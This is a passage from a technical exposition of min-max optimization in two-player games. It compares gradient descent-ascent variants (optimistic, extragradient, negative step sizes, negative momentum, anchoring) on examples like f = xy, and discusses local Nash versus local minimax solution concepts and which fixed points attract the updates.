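z_{t+1} = z_t − 2ηV(z_t) + ηV(z_{t−1})

This update steps along V(z_t) plus the latest change in V, which serves as an estimate of the next change. If the players stay at z, the latest change is zero and the rule reduces to ηV(z) = 0, so the fixed points are the zeros of V for every η > 0.

If the first step on xy uses the starting point as its own predecessor, the squared distance after t steps with η = 0.5 is exactly

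(1 + t + t²/2)/2ᵗ

The distance from the equilibrium rises to 1.25 at first, but falls to 0.015 after 20 steps. A step size of 0.5 is the best for this method on xy. The updates diverge at step sizes above 1/√3, or about 0.577.

In strongly convex-strongly concave games, extragradient and optimistic GDA both need a number of steps proportional to κ from any starting point. In terms of Lee and colleagues' separate condition numbers, extragradient needs a number of steps proportional to κx + κy + κxy, so the interaction term is no longer squared. Their Alex-GDA method, which combines alternation with extrapolated points, reaches the same rate with one gradient per player per step. Unlike plain alternating GDA, it also converges on bilinear games. For GANs, optimism seems to have much the same effect as alternation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it improved simultaneous training but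 made little difference to alternating training.

The factor 0.8125 depends on the strength of the interaction. For f(x, y) = σxy, the extragradient factor is 1 − η²σ² + η⁴σ⁴, and with σ = 0.01 and η = 0.5, a thousandfold cut in distance takes about 550,000 steps. Rates that hold for all bilinear games are therefore usually stated in terms of the length of the gradient, which is already small when the interaction is weak. For extragradient with a fixed step size, the gradient length at the last point shrinks only as 1/√T, where T is the number of steps.

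*Accelerating Min-Max Optimization via Power-Law Stepsizes* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the step size over time is enough to speed up convergence. Its schedules mix many ordinary steps with occasional very large ones, which make progress where the interaction is weak. If the trial step and the real step have the same size, the rate improves to nearly T^(−2/3), and no schedule with equal sizes can do better. If the two sizes differ, the rate comes close to 1/T, the best possible for any gradient method. The theorems cover only unconstrained games that are linear in each player's variable, where even a very large trial step creates no extra fixed points. On xy, for example, a trial step from any point other than the origin lands farther from the origin, so it can't land on the origin itself.

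### Stepping backwards

Shugart and Altschuler keep the simultaneous rule and change only its step sizes, α for the x-player and β for the y-player. A negative α makes the x-player ascend, and a negative β makes the y-player descend. As long as neither step size is zero, the fixed points of each single step are still exactly the points where V = 0.

For bilinear games, they pair the steps. In the first step α = h and β = −h, and in the second α = −h and β = h. On xy, the first step multiplies (x, y) by the matrix with rows (1, −h) and (−h, 1), and the second by the matrix with rows (1, h) and (h, 1). The top row of their product is

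(1 − h², −h + h) = (1 − h², 0)

The bottom row is likewise (0, 1 − h²), so the pair of steps moves the players straight towards the equilibrium. With h = 0.5, every pair multiplies their distance from it by 0.75. From (1, 0), the players first move out to (1, −0.5) and then in to (0.75, 0).

Each step alone expands one direction. The first multiplies (1, −1) by 1 + h and (1, 1) by 1 − h, and the second swaps these factors. Together they multiply both directions by (1 + h)(1 − h), which is below 1 for h between 0 and 1.

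Shugart and Altschuler also prove that step sizes that make the rule converge on xy must vary over time, differ between the players and sometimes be negative. If no step size is negative, the determinant of each step, 1 + αβ, is at least 1, so the steps never shrink areas. The same is true of equal step sizes, even negative ones, because the determinant is then 1 + α². If α and β never change, every step applies the same matrix, whose eigenvalues are 1 ± i√(αβ), or 1 ± √(−αβ) when the signs differ. At least one of these eigenvalues has size 1 or more.

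The same proof covers every bilinear game with a nonzero matrix B, once a change of coordinates splits it into scaled copies of xy.

Equal and opposite steps can fail outside bilinear and quadratic games. Suppose that f depends only on x and equals ½x² for |x| ≤ 1 and |x| − ½ beyond that. This function is smooth and convex, and its slope is 1 for every x above 1. Starting from x = 3 with h = 0.5, the x-player alternates between 2.5 and 3. The pair of steps therefore leaves x = 3 fixed, although neither step does so alone. For general convex-concave games, Shugart and Altschuler therefore let one player take a single forward step while the other steps back and then forward, and choose the roles at random for each pair of steps. On average, both players then make net forward progress.

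The guarantees for this schedule depend on the curvature of f. If f is smooth and convex-concave, the average squared gradient length over T pairs falls in proportion to 1/T. The same bound holds for the best point visited, and in expectation for one picked at random, but the last point may be worse. If f is also strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y, the last point converges in a number of steps proportional to κ.

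For bilinear and quadratic convex-concave games, where the method uses equal and opposite steps, all the guarantees apply to the last point. When the step sizes are designed for a given number of steps, the gradient length after 2T steps is at most L‖z₀ − z*‖/(2T + 1), the best worst-case bound any gradient method can achieve.

### Negative momentum

Momentum adds a multiple of the previous move to each new one. With a positive multiple it speeds up gradient descent on many functions, but on xy it cannot stop simultaneous GDA from diverging. A negative multiple m damps the rotation instead. Combined with alternation, the rule is

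x_{t+1} = x_t − η∇x f(x_t, y_t) + m(x_t − x_{t−1})

y_{t+1} = y_t + η∇y f(x_{t+1}, y_t) + m(y_t − y_{t−1})

When the iterates stop changing, the momentum terms are zero and the update reduces to alternating GDA, so the fixed points are the same. On xy with step size η = 0.5 and momentum m = −0.5, the iterates spiral slowly toward the equilibrium and are 0.51 away from it after 20 steps. Without alternation, the method does not converge on xy for any choice of η and m.

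Until 2026, negative momentum looked weaker than extragradient and optimism because it had no global guarantee for general convex-concave games and a lower bound on steps proportional to κ^1.5 for strongly convex-strongly concave ones. *Negative Momentum for Convex-Concave Optimization* (Shugart, Wang and Altschuler, 2026) points out that this lower bound applies only to simultaneous updates. It proves that with alternating updates, η = 1/(5L) and m = −½, the last point needs a number of steps proportional to κ, as with extragradient. For smooth convex-concave games, it proves that the average squared gradient length falls as 1/T, a guarantee that applies to the best point or a random one, as with negative step sizes.

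### A pull towards the start

Anchored GDA adds a pull back towards the starting point z₀, with a weight w_t that changes over time:

z_{t+1} = z_t − η_tV(z_t) + w_t(z₀ − z_t)

Unlike the other changes, anchoring does not strictly keep the fixed points. At an equilibrium other than z₀, V is zero but the pull is not, so the players move away. With a constant step size and weight, the rule has the wrong fixed point. On xy with η = 0.5 and w = 0.2, players starting at (1, 0) converge to (0.14, 0.34), where the pull balances the gradient step. The weight therefore has to shrink faster than the step size.

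Surina and colleagues use

η_t = 1/(L√(t + γ)) and w_t = γ/(t + γ), with γ ≥ 2

An AI system at Google DeepMind found a proof that, for every smooth convex-concave game with an equilibrium, the squared gradient length at the last point is at most a constant divided by t. It wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Earlier work by Ryu, Yuan and Yin had come arbitrarily close to this rate without reaching it.

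The proof first shows that the players never go farther from an equilibrium than √12 times their initial distance, and then that the length of each move shrinks at least as fast as 1/t. Rearranging the rule turns these facts into a bound on the gradient:

V(z_t) = (z_t − z_{t+1})/η_t + (w_t/η_t)(z₀ − z_t)

Dividing by η_t multiplies the length of the last move by a factor of order √t, so the result is of order 1/√t. The ratio w_t/η_t also falls as 1/√t, while z₀ − z_t stays bounded. The gradient length therefore falls at least as fast as 1/√t.

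On xy, γ = 4 makes the first step size 0.5. The distance to the origin is still 0.68 after 20 steps and eventually falls like 4/√t, so getting within 0.01 takes about 160,000 steps. The norm of the gradient of xy equals the distance to the origin, so the 1/√t rate is exact for this schedule.

*Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) extends the result to constrained games by projecting after each anchored step. It also compares anchoring with looking ahead. Either alone gives a gradient length of order 1/√T at the last point, while methods that combine them reach the optimal 1/T.

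Noisy gradients are another reason to pull the players towards a fixed reference point. Zheng, Li and So (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Methods for Constrained Convex-Concave Minimax Problems*, note that noise can stop the last points of extragradient and optimistic GDA from converging, even on bilinear games. They add (τ/2)‖x‖² − (τ/2)‖y‖² to f, which makes it strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y but also moves the equilibrium. For f(x, y) = (x − 1)(y − 1), τ = 0.1 moves it from (1, 1) to about (1.09, 0.89). A larger τ reduces the effect of the noise more but moves the equilibrium farther. They shrink τ over time and obtain a gradient length of order T^(−1/4) at the last point of extragradient in unconstrained games.

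### The methods compared on xy

The table lists the distance from the equilibrium after 20 steps, starting at (1, 0). The ranking depends heavily on the step size. A step size of 0.5 is best for the optimistic update, but paired steps of size 1 and varying sign would reach the equilibrium in two steps.

| Method, with step size 0.5 | Gradients per player per step | Behaviour on xy | Distance after 20 steps |
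|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous GDA | 1 | Squared distance grows by 25% per step | 9.31 |
| Alternating GDA | 1 | Circles on an ellipse | 1.14 |
| Anchored GDA (γ = 4, step size shrinking from 0.5) | 1 | Distance eventually falls like 4/√t | 0.68 |
| Alternating GDA with negative momentum (m = −0.5) | 1 | Distance falls by about 4% per step in the long run | 0.51 |
| Extragradient | 2 | Squared distance times 0.8125 per step | 0.125 |
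| Steps of varying sign | 1 | Distance times 0.75 per pair of steps | 0.056 |
| Optimistic update | 1 | Squared distance roughly halves per step in the long run | 0.015 |

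## What fixed points are when the game is not convex-concave

In a convex-concave game, every point where V = 0 is a Nash equilibrium. In other games, a player's choice at such a point may be the best nearby, the worst nearby or neither. Telling these cases apart usually takes second derivatives and a decision about what should count as a solution. A better update rule can bring the players to a fixed point faster, but it doesn't change which of these cases the point falls into.

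In the Hessian of f, the block H_xx holds the second derivatives in x, which are the x-player's curvatures, and H_yy holds those in y. H_xy holds the mixed derivatives, and H_yx is its transpose. A symmetric matrix M is positive definite if uᵀMu > 0 for every nonzero vector u, and positive semidefinite if uᵀMu ≥ 0. Reversing the inequalities defines negative definite and negative semidefinite matrices. If each player has a single variable, the blocks are numbers, and the signs of H_xx and H_yy determine their definiteness.

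### Local Nash equilibria

A pair (x*, y*) is a local Nash equilibrium if there is some δ > 0 such that

f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ f(x, y*)

for every x within δ of x* and every y within δ of y*. Like any Nash equilibrium, such a point has V = 0 if there are no constraints.

Where the slopes are zero, a small move u by the x-player alone changes f by about ½uᵀH_xx u. A direction of negative curvature would let the x-player lower f, so H_xx must be positive semidefinite at a local Nash equilibrium. By the same argument, H_yy must be negative semidefinite. A point is guaranteed to be a local Nash equilibrium if V = 0, H_xx is positive definite and H_yy is negative definite. Mazumdar, Jordan and Sastry (2019), in *On Finding Local Nash Equilibria (and Only Local Nash Equilibria)*, call such a point a differential Nash equilibrium and note that almost all local Nash equilibria, in a formal sense,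 are of this kind. The curvature conditions don't involve H_xy, because only one player moves at a time.

If a point passes the necessary test but not the sufficient one, second derivatives can't determine whether it is a local Nash equilibrium. The origin is such a point for both f = x⁴ − y⁴ and f = x³ − y². It is a Nash equilibrium of the first game but not of the second, where the x-player can lower f by making x slightly negative.

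A local Nash equilibrium need not be a Nash equilibrium. For f(x, y) = x² cos y − y², the update has a fixed point near (3.07, 4.71). At that point, changing x alone doesn't change f, and the second derivative of f in y is −2. Neither player can gain from a small move, so the point is a local Nash equilibrium. It is not a Nash equilibrium because the y-player could gain by moving to y = 0.

### Infinitely many fixed points and no equilibrium

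Jin and colleagues use f(x, y) = sin(x + y) to show that a smooth game may have no Nash equilibrium, local or global. Both partial derivatives equal cos(x + y), so V is zero on the parallel lines where x + y is π/2 plus an integer multiple of π. All the second derivatives equal −sin(x + y). On the lines where f = 1, both players' curvatures are −1, so the x-player can lower f by moving either way. On the lines where f = −1, both curvatures are 1, so the y-player can raise f by moving either way. Every fixed point therefore fails the necessary test for a local Nash equilibrium.

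Both players affect f through the same sum. For any y, the x-player can choose x to make f equal −1, and for any x, the y-player can choose y to make f equal 1. Since f cannot take both values at once, no pair (x, y) satisfies both players.

Simultaneous GDA subtracts η cos(x + y) from x and adds the same amount to y, so x + y never changes, and therefore neither do the gradients. From (0, 0) with η = 0.1, the players reach (−0.1, 0.1) after one step and (−10, 10) after a hundred, and f is still 0. From any start that isn't a fixed point, they move in opposite directions at a constant speed, and the gap between them eventually grows without limit.

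### When the x-player moves first

The value of sin(x + y) depends entirely on who moves second. If the x-player commits first, the y-player replies and gets 1. If the y-player commits first, the result is −1. A game with such an order is a sequential game, or Stackelberg game, after the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg. With the x-player first, its solutions are the global minimax points. At such a point, y* is a best reply to x*, and x* minimizes

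φ(x) = max_y f(x, y)

which is the value of f after the y-player's best reply. If f is continuous and both sets are compact, a global minimax point always exists, which is not true of a Nash equilibrium.

Finding the best reply over a whole set is generally too hard, so Jin and colleagues define a local version. A pair (x*, y*) is a local minimax point if there are a δ₀ > 0 and a function h, with h(δ) → 0 as δ → 0, such that for every positive δ up to δ₀

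f(x*, y) ≤ f(x*, y*) ≤ max over ‖y′ − y*‖ ≤ h(δ) of f(x, y′)

whenever x is within δ of x* and y is within δ of y*. By the left-hand inequality, y* is the best reply to x* among nearby ones. By the right-hand inequality, if the x-player moves by up to δ, the y-player has a reply within h(δ) of y* that brings f back to at least its old value. If h is zero, the y-player can't reply at all and the definition becomes that of a local Nash equilibrium. Every local Nash equilibrium is therefore a local minimax point.

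Without constraints, every local minimax point (x*, y*) is a fixed point. Since y* is a local maximum of f(x*, ·), ∇y f = 0. If ∇x f were not zero, the x-player could lower f with a short enough step against it, even after the y-player replied, so (x*, y*) would not be a local minimax point. This is because the reply stays so close to y* that it barely changes ∇x f and cannot raise f on its own.

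The second-order test has to include the reply. Suppose that V = 0 and H_yy is negative definite. If the x-player moves by u and the y-player replies by v, f changes by about

½uᵀH_xx u + uᵀH_xy v + ½vᵀH_yy v

The y-player's best reply is v = −H_yy⁻¹H_yx u. Substituting it gives ½uᵀSu, where

S = H_xx − H_xy H_yy⁻¹ H_yx

This matrix is the Schur complement of H_yy in the Hessian. It measures the curvature that the x-player faces when the y-player adjusts to each move. If S is positive definite, every small move by the x-player raises f after the y-player replies, and the point is a strict local minimax point. If S has a direction of negative curvature, the point isn't local minimax. The y-player's reply never lowers f, so S is at least as large as H_xx along every direction, and a point can meet this condition without meeting the one for a Nash equilibrium.

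That happens at the origin of f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y². Here H_xx = −2, H_yy = −2 and H_xy = 5, so

S = −2 − 5 × (−½) × 5 = 10.5

Let f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y², where the x-player minimizes f and the y-player maximizes it. The origin is not a local Nash equilibrium, because if y stays at 0, the x-player can lower f from 0 to −0.01 by moving to x = 0.1. But the y-player's best reply to that move is y = 0.25, which raises f to 0.0525, so an x-player who moves first and expects this reply stays at 0. This holds only if the interaction term is strong enough to make S = H_xx − H_xy H_yy⁻¹ H_yx positive. If 5xy becomes xy, S is −1.5 and the x-player gains by moving even after the best reply. Without the interaction term, S equals H_xx, which is −2.

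For sin(x + y), every fixed point with f = 1 is a local minimax point, because the y-player can cancel any move u by the x-player by replying with −u. The cancellation is exact, so S = 0 and the sufficient test doesn't detect these points.

Exchanging the players' roles gives local maximin points, which suit games where the y-player moves first. For f(x, y) = sin(x + y), the fixed points where f = −1 are local maximin points. A point that is both local minimax and local maximin is a local Nash equilibrium, because each player's choice is then a best reply among nearby choices.

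### Solutions that are not fixed points

A global minimax point can lie where V is not zero. Jin and colleagues' example is

f(x, y) = 0.2xy − cos y, with x between −1 and 1 and y between −2π and 2π

If x = 0, the y-player's best replies are π and −π, and both give f = 1. The best reply is near π when x is slightly positive and near −π when x is slightly negative. Either way f rises by about 0.63|x|, so the x-player does best at x = 0. The global solutions are therefore (0, π) and (0, −π).

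At (0, π), however, the x-player's slope is 0.2π, or about 0.63. Simultaneous GDA therefore moves x below zero, which lowers the value as long as y stays near π. At x = −0.1, the y-player's best reply near π gives 0.937, but a reply near −π gives 1.063. The gradient at (0, π) does not reflect that reply, which is more than six units away. Both solutions are inside the box and V is not zero at either, so neither is a local minimax point.

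The only fixed point inside the box is (0, 0), where y = 0 is among the worst replies to x = 0. Projection adds fixed points on the edge, such as the one at about (1, −2.94). This point is a local Nash equilibrium, because the constraint stops the x-player from moving past the edge and no small move helps the y-player. The value of f there is 0.39, which is better for the x-player than the global solution's value of 1, but a y-player that searched the whole range could raise f to 1.65 by playing the best reply to x = 1, about 3.34.

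An older definition, which Yuri Evtushenko published in 1974, does admit (0, −π). It requires a point to be a global minimax point within some neighbourhood. Jin and colleagues object that this isn't a truly local property, because it depends on values of f far from the point. In the full box, (0, −π) qualifies. If y may only range from −2π to 0, it doesn't qualify for any choice of neighbourhood, because replies near π are no longer available.

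Even f = xy has global minimax points that are not fixed. Any x other than 0 lets the y-player raise f without limit, while x = 0 makes f zero whatever the reply, so (0, 1) is a global minimax point although V = (1, 0) there. A global minimax point that is fixed need not be local minimax. *Optimality and Stability in Non-convex Smooth Games* (Zhang et al.) gives the example of f = x³y at (0, 1), which is global minimax for the same reason and where V is zero. If the y-player can only move a distance of, say, ½ from y = 1, then y stays positive and the x-player can lower f by making x negative.

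Some games have no local minimax point at all. For y² − 2xy with x and y in [−1, 1], the projected update has exactly three fixed points, (0, 0), (1, 1) and (−1, −1). At each one, y is the worst possible reply to x. The global minimax points are (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are not fixed points because the derivative in x is not zero there.

Jin and colleagues prove that a global minimax point of a twice-differentiable f is also local minimax if, for every x, each local maximum of f(x, ·) is global and f(x, ·) is strongly concave near it. These conditions rule out the sudden, distant jumps in the reply that occur in the cosine game.

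Many of these difficulties do not appear in quadratic games. Zhang and colleagues prove that in an unconstrained quadratic game every local minimax point is also a global one, and every global minimax point with V = 0 is also local minimax. They also prove that if such a game has both global minimax and global maximin points, it has a Nash equilibrium. This last result also fails in general for non-quadratic games. For x⁴/4 − x²/2 + xy, the optimal value is 0 when the x-player moves first (at x = 0) and −¼ when the y-player moves first (at y = 0). The values differ, so there is no Nash equilibrium. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against treating quadratic games as typical, although much of the literature takes its examples from them.

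### When second derivatives cannot decide

The Schur complement requires an invertible H_yy, which many games don't have. For example, −x² and −x² + xy³ have the same second derivatives at the origin, where only H_xx = −2 is nonzero. The origin is not a local minimax point of −x², because the y-player has no influence. Zhang and colleagues show that it is one for −x² + xy³. If the y-player can reply within distance ε of the origin, the best reply gives ε³|x| − x², which is at least 0 whenever |x| ≤ ε³. A test based only on second derivatives at the origin therefore can't distinguish the two games.

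Zhang and colleagues extend the tests to such cases by looking at how f changes along each direction in which the x-player might move, after the y-player's best nearby reply. If f initially rises at a positive rate along a direction, its curvature in x is irrelevant there. In the example, moving either way from 0 initially raises f at the rate ε³, which outweighs the −x² term close to 0. A second-order condition applies only along directions where this rate is zero, and even there it may depend on higher derivatives of f in y.

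To cancel the x-player's gain at x = 0.001 in this game, the y-player must move at least 0.1, a hundred times as far as the x-player, and this ratio grows without limit as x shrinks. *Calm local optimality for nonconvex-nonconcave minimax problems* (2023) excludes such points by requiring h(δ) to be at most a constant times δ, and calls the remaining points calm local minimax points. *Calm local optimality for couple-constrained minimax problems* (Ma and Ye, 2025) extends the idea to functions that need not be smooth and to games in which the x-player's choice changes which replies are available.

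Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Beyond Second-Order Stationarity*, give the origin of f(x, y) = −x² + 2xy as an example of a calm local minimax point with H_yy = 0. For any x, the y-player can bring f back to 0 by choosing y = x/2. Adding y³ to f changes none of the second derivatives at the origin, but f(0, y) becomes y³, so the y-player can gain by increasing y from 0 and the origin is no longer local minimax. They point out that a point can satisfy all the second-order necessary conditions and still not be a local maximum for the y-player. Their method also compares values of f at nearby choices of y, because derivatives at a single point may not be enough to distinguish these cases.

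Another way to compare local minimax points with local Nash equilibria is to limit the y-player's replies to a radius ε and measure how far the x-player can move without finding an improvement. For −x² + 5xy − y² at the origin, that distance is about 4.8ε, which goes to zero with ε. Zhang and colleagues prove that a local minimax point of a continuous f is a local Nash equilibrium if one neighbourhood of x*, the same for every small ε, contains no improvement for the x-player.

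### Nash or minimax?

Mazumdar and colleagues argue that only local Nash equilibria should count as solutions. If the players don't cooperate and nothing restricts f, they write, a local Nash equilibrium is the best that both can hope for. At any other fixed point where the curvatures are not zero, at least one player can gain by moving alone in some direction. The researchers regard such points as products of the gradient dynamics rather than solutions, and design an algorithm to avoid them. By this standard, the origin is not a solution for f = −x² + 5xy − y², because the x-player could gain by moving away from it if y were fixed at 0.

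Jin and colleagues reply, in effect, that y responds to x. In adversarial training, the attacker responds to whatever classifier the x-player picks. Suppose that a small change to the classifier lowers its error on the current attacks but lets new attacks do more damage. The x-player would regret not making that change only if the attacker had to keep using the old attacks. The standard formulation of GANs has the same order of play, with the discriminator judging a given generator. Michael I. Jordan is an author of both papers in this disagreement.

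Many later authors take the sequential view. In *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) propose a closely related notion. Jin and colleagues show that it is equivalent to a strict local minimax point when H_yy is invertible. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents GANs as Stackelberg games and defines their solutions accordingly.

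Experiments with GANs give the Nash view little support, but they don't establish the alternative. *Taming GANs with Lookahead-Minmax* (2020) cites a finding by Berard and colleagues that GAN training does not converge to differential Nash equilibria, although its generators often perform well. A good generator evidently doesn't require a Nash equilibrium. Fiez and colleagues left open whether the points that training reaches are local minimax.

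The sequential view seems to fit adversarial training better, since real attackers can study a classifier after its release. But a local minimax point protects only against small changes to the previous attack, and attackers can make large ones. The point (1, −2.94) in the cosine game satisfies every local condition, yet a distant reply raises f from 0.39 to 1.65. If the two players must commit at the same time, the x-player can't count on the y-player's reply to make −x² + 5xy − y² safe, and Nash equilibrium is the natural standard.

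The order of play stops mattering if the players may choose at random. For a continuous f on compact sets, a 1952 theorem by Irving Glicksberg guarantees an equilibrium in probability distributions, even without convexity. For f(x, y) = sin(x + y), with both variables between 0 and 2π, each player can choose uniformly from the whole range. The average of f is then 0 whatever the other player does. Jin and colleagues show that a first mover can approximate such a strategy by choosing N ordinary points and using each equally often. In this example, the two points x₁ = 0 and x₂ = π are enough, because the average of sin(x₁ + y) and sin(x₂ + y) is 0 for every y. In general, the N their theorem requires grows in proportion to the number of variables the y-player controls, so the approach takes a lot of computation for neural networks.

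For games with no fixed order of play, Zhang and colleagues propose a wider class called local robust points. At such a point, each player's choice is locally the best one against the worst that a nearby opponent could do. All local minimax and local maximin points are local robust points, and all local robust points inside the allowed sets are fixed points. The class is so wide that it includes the origin of −x² + xy + y², where each player's choice is the worst one nearby if the other stays put. Zhang and colleagues say that the right definition of local optimality is still under debate. They also find that standard gradient methods often fail at local minimax points where H_yy is not invertible, and conclude that such games need either new algorithms or notions of optimality beyond both Nash and minimax.

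### The classes side by side

The tests in the table assume that f is twice continuously differentiable and that the point is not on the edge of the allowed set.

| Class | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | V = 0 | −x² − y² at (0, 0), which belongs to none of the classes below |
| Nash equilibrium | V = 0 is necessary, and also sufficient if f is convex-concave | ½x² + 2xy − ½y² at (0, 0) |
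| Local Nash equilibrium | Necessary: V = 0, H_xx positive semidefinite, H_yy negative semidefinite. Sufficient: V = 0, H_xx positive definite, H_yy negative definite | x³ − x − y² at (1/√3, 0), where the x-player could still gain by moving far to the left |
| Local minimax point | Necessary: V = 0, H_yy negative semidefinite and, if H_yy is invertible, S positive semidefinite. Sufficient: V = 0, H_yy negative definite, S positive definite | −x² + 5xy − y² at (0, 0) |
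| Local maximin point | Sufficient: V = 0, H_xx positive definite, H_yy − H_yx H_xx⁻¹ H_xy negative definite | x² + 5xy + y² at (0, 0) |
| Global minimax point | y* maximizes f(x*, ·) and x* minimizes φ, but V need not be 0 | 0.2xy − cos y at (0, π), on the box above |

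## Which fixed points attract the updates

A fixed point can be a Nash equilibrium, a local minimax point or neither, depending on what the players could gain by moving. Simultaneous GDA's convergence to it depends on the eigenvalues of J, as in convex-concave games. If all the eigenvalues have positive real parts, the updates converge from nearby starting points for small enough step sizes. The updates can therefore converge to a point where one player could still gain by moving alone, and they can move away from a point that solves the sequential game.

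### The test with one variable each

Suppose that x and y are single numbers. At a fixed point, let a be the second derivative of f in x, d minus its second derivative in y, and c the mixed derivative. Then J has rows (a, c) and (−c, d). Its eigenvalues add up to a + d and multiply to ad + c², so both have positive real parts exactly when

a + d > 0 and ad + c² > 0

A positive a means that the x-player's own curvature pulls x back towards the point, and a positive d means the same for y. At a strict local Nash equilibrium, H_xx is positive definite and H_yy is negative definite, so a and d are both positive and the point meets the conditions for attraction. A point where both are negative does not. If only one is positive, it must be larger in absolute value than the other, and the interaction must be strong enough that c² exceeds |ad|. Mazumdar and colleagues give the same conditions for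 an attracting point that is not a local Nash equilibrium.

When each player has one variable, every point that passes the stability test is a local solution of at least one of the two sequential games. If d > 0, the Schur complement S = (ad + c²)/d is positive, so the point is a local minimax point. If d ≤ 0, then a must be positive, and the point is a local maximin point by the same calculation with the players exchanged.

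With more variables, a point can pass and be neither. For equal step sizes, an example by Jin and colleagues becomes

f = x₁² + 2x₁y₁ + ½y₁² − ½x₂² + 2x₂y₂ − y₂²

This game is the sum of two separate games. In the first, a = 2, d = −1 and c = 2, and in the second, a = −1, d = 2 and c = 2. Both have a + d = 1 and ad + c² = 2, so the origin attracts the updates. But y₁ = 0 is the y-player's worst choice in the first game, and x₂ = 0 is the x-player's worst choice in the second.

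No point that passes the test is a local minimum or maximum of f, although Mazumdar and colleagues also write that such points could attract the updates in this way. Reversing the signs of the y-player's rows in the Hessian H gives J, so J = DH, where D is diagonal with entries 1 and −1. At a minimum where J is invertible, H is positive definite, and J has the same eigenvalues as the symmetric matrix H^½DH^½, which has one negative eigenvalue for each of the y-player's variables. At a maximum where J is invertible, J has one negative eigenvalue for each of the x-player's variables.

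### Attraction without a Nash equilibrium

Daskalakis and Panageas prove that every strict local Nash equilibrium attracts the updates if the steps are small enough, regardless of the number of variables. The argument that rules out eigenvalues with negative real parts in convex-concave games also applies here, and strict curvature makes every real part positive.

An equilibrium that isn't strict may or may not attract the updates. They spiral away from the equilibrium of xy, which has no curvature in x or y alone. For x⁴ − y⁴, all the eigenvalues are zero, so the eigenvalue test is inconclusive. The updates still converge from nearby points because each step multiplies x by 1 − 4ηx² and y by 1 − 4ηy², but they slow down as they approach the equilibrium.

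The converse of the theorem is false. The counterexample that Daskalakis and Panageas give is

f(x, y) = −x²/8 − y²/2 + 0.6xy

At the origin, J has rows (−0.25, 0.6) and (−0.6, 1), and its eigenvalues are 0.2 and 0.55. The updates therefore converge to (0, 0) for every step size below 2/0.55, or about 3.6. But with y held at 0, f equals −x²/8, so the x-player can lower f by moving in either direction.

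The first few steps show why x doesn't diverge. From (1, 0) with η = 0.5, x rises to 1.125, then to 1.176, and barely moves on the third step, while y climbs from 0 to 0.3, 0.49 and 0.60. Once y exceeds about 0.42 times x, the interaction term outweighs the x-player's own slope, and x starts to fall. In the long run, each step cuts the distance to the origin by 10 per cent.

In the sequential game, the y-player's best reply to x is 0.6x, which gives f the value 0.055x². An x-player who expects that reply therefore does best at 0. The Schur complement is 0.11, and the origin is a strict local minimax point.

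### Points that almost no start reaches

A fixed point is linearly unstable if the update's derivative there has an eigenvalue with absolute value above 1. Daskalakis and Panageas prove that if f is twice differentiable and L-smooth and η is below 1/L, the set of starting points from which the updates converge to a linearly unstable fixed point has volume zero. If the starting point is drawn from any distribution with a density, the updates therefore converge to such a point with probability zero.

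For −x² − y², each step multiplies x by 1 + 2η and y by 1 − 2η. With a small step size, the updates converge to the origin only if they start on the line x = 0, which has zero area. Near a general unstable fixed point, the starting points that lead to it lie on a curved surface with fewer dimensions than the whole space.

The bound on η stops the updates from jumping onto that surface. Suppose that f depends only on x, has slope x wherever |x| > 1, and has a local maximum with negative curvature at 0. With η = 1, every starting point with |x| > 1 moves to the maximum in one step and stays there. But the slope of f is 0 at the maximum, turns negative just to its right, and reaches 1 at x = 1, so the curvature must exceed 1 somewhere in between. Then L > 1, η is larger than 1/L, and the theorem does not apply. When η is below 1/L, the update is locally invertible and can't map a region with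 positive volume onto a set with zero volume.

Unstable points can still affect a real run, despite the volume-zero result. For −x² − y² with η = 0.1, players who start at (0.000001, 1) are within 0.002 of the origin after 40 steps. A program that stops when V is small could report that point as a solution, although x would pass 1 after about 36 more steps. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the updates converge at all.

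### Ten thousand random starts

To see how often each kind of point wins, Daskalakis and Panageas built a game with several fixed points and ran it from 10,000 random starts in the square where x and y lie between −5 and 5. They combined the counterexample, f₁, with f₂(x, y) = ½x² + ½y² + 4xy. The formula printed in the paper does not match its table of results, since (1, 1) is not even a fixed point of it. The following function does match:

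f(x, y) = f₁(x − 1, y − 1)x²y² + f₂(x, y)(x − 1)²(y − 1)²

Near (1, 1) this behaves like the counterexample, and near (0, 0) like f₂. They ran the optimistic update from random starts as well.

| Fixed point | Kind | Simultaneous GDA | Optimistic update |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Strict local Nash equilibrium | 78% | 35.4% |
| (1, 1) | Local minimax, not local Nash | 19% | 29% |
| (0, 0) | Local maximin, not local Nash | 0% | 25.8% |
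| (0, 1) | Worst nearby choice for both players | 0% | 0% |
| (0.33, 0.34) | Local maximum of f | 0% | 0% |
| No convergence | | 3% | 9.8% |

About one in five converging runs of simultaneous GDA ended at a point where the x-player could gain by moving alone. None reached an unstable point, which is what the theorem would suggest, although this f is a degree-six polynomial and so isn't L-smooth on the whole plane.

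The optimistic update did worse at finding the local Nash equilibrium because it has more attracting points. At (0, 0), the eigenvalues of J are i√15 and −i√15. Simultaneous GDA spirals away from such a point, as it does for xy, while the optimistic update spirals towards it. This helps for xy, where the origin is the equilibrium, but here the y-player's choice at (0, 0) is the worst one nearby. Daskalakis and Panageas prove that, if stability allows eigenvalues of absolute value exactly 1, then for η below 1/(2L) every linearly stable point of simultaneous GDA is also linearly stable for the optimistic update, which can have others.

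The optimistic method did better in a second test, where each player had five variables and the origin was a strict local Nash equilibrium of an otherwise random polynomial game. It reached the origin in 87 per cent of runs, against 79.3 per cent for simultaneous GDA.

### Unequal step sizes

So far both players have used the same step size. Let the x-player use α and the y-player β. With one variable each, the test becomes

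αa + βd > 0 and ad + c² > 0

Only the first condition depends on the step sizes. For f(x, y) = −x² + 5xy − y², a = −2, d = 2 and c = 5, so the second condition holds and the first requires β > α. With equal steps of size η, both eigenvalues of the update have squared magnitude 1 + 21η², and the iterates spiral away from the origin, even though it is a local minimax point.

If the y-player's step is twice the x-player's, the squared size becomes

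1 − 2α + 42α²

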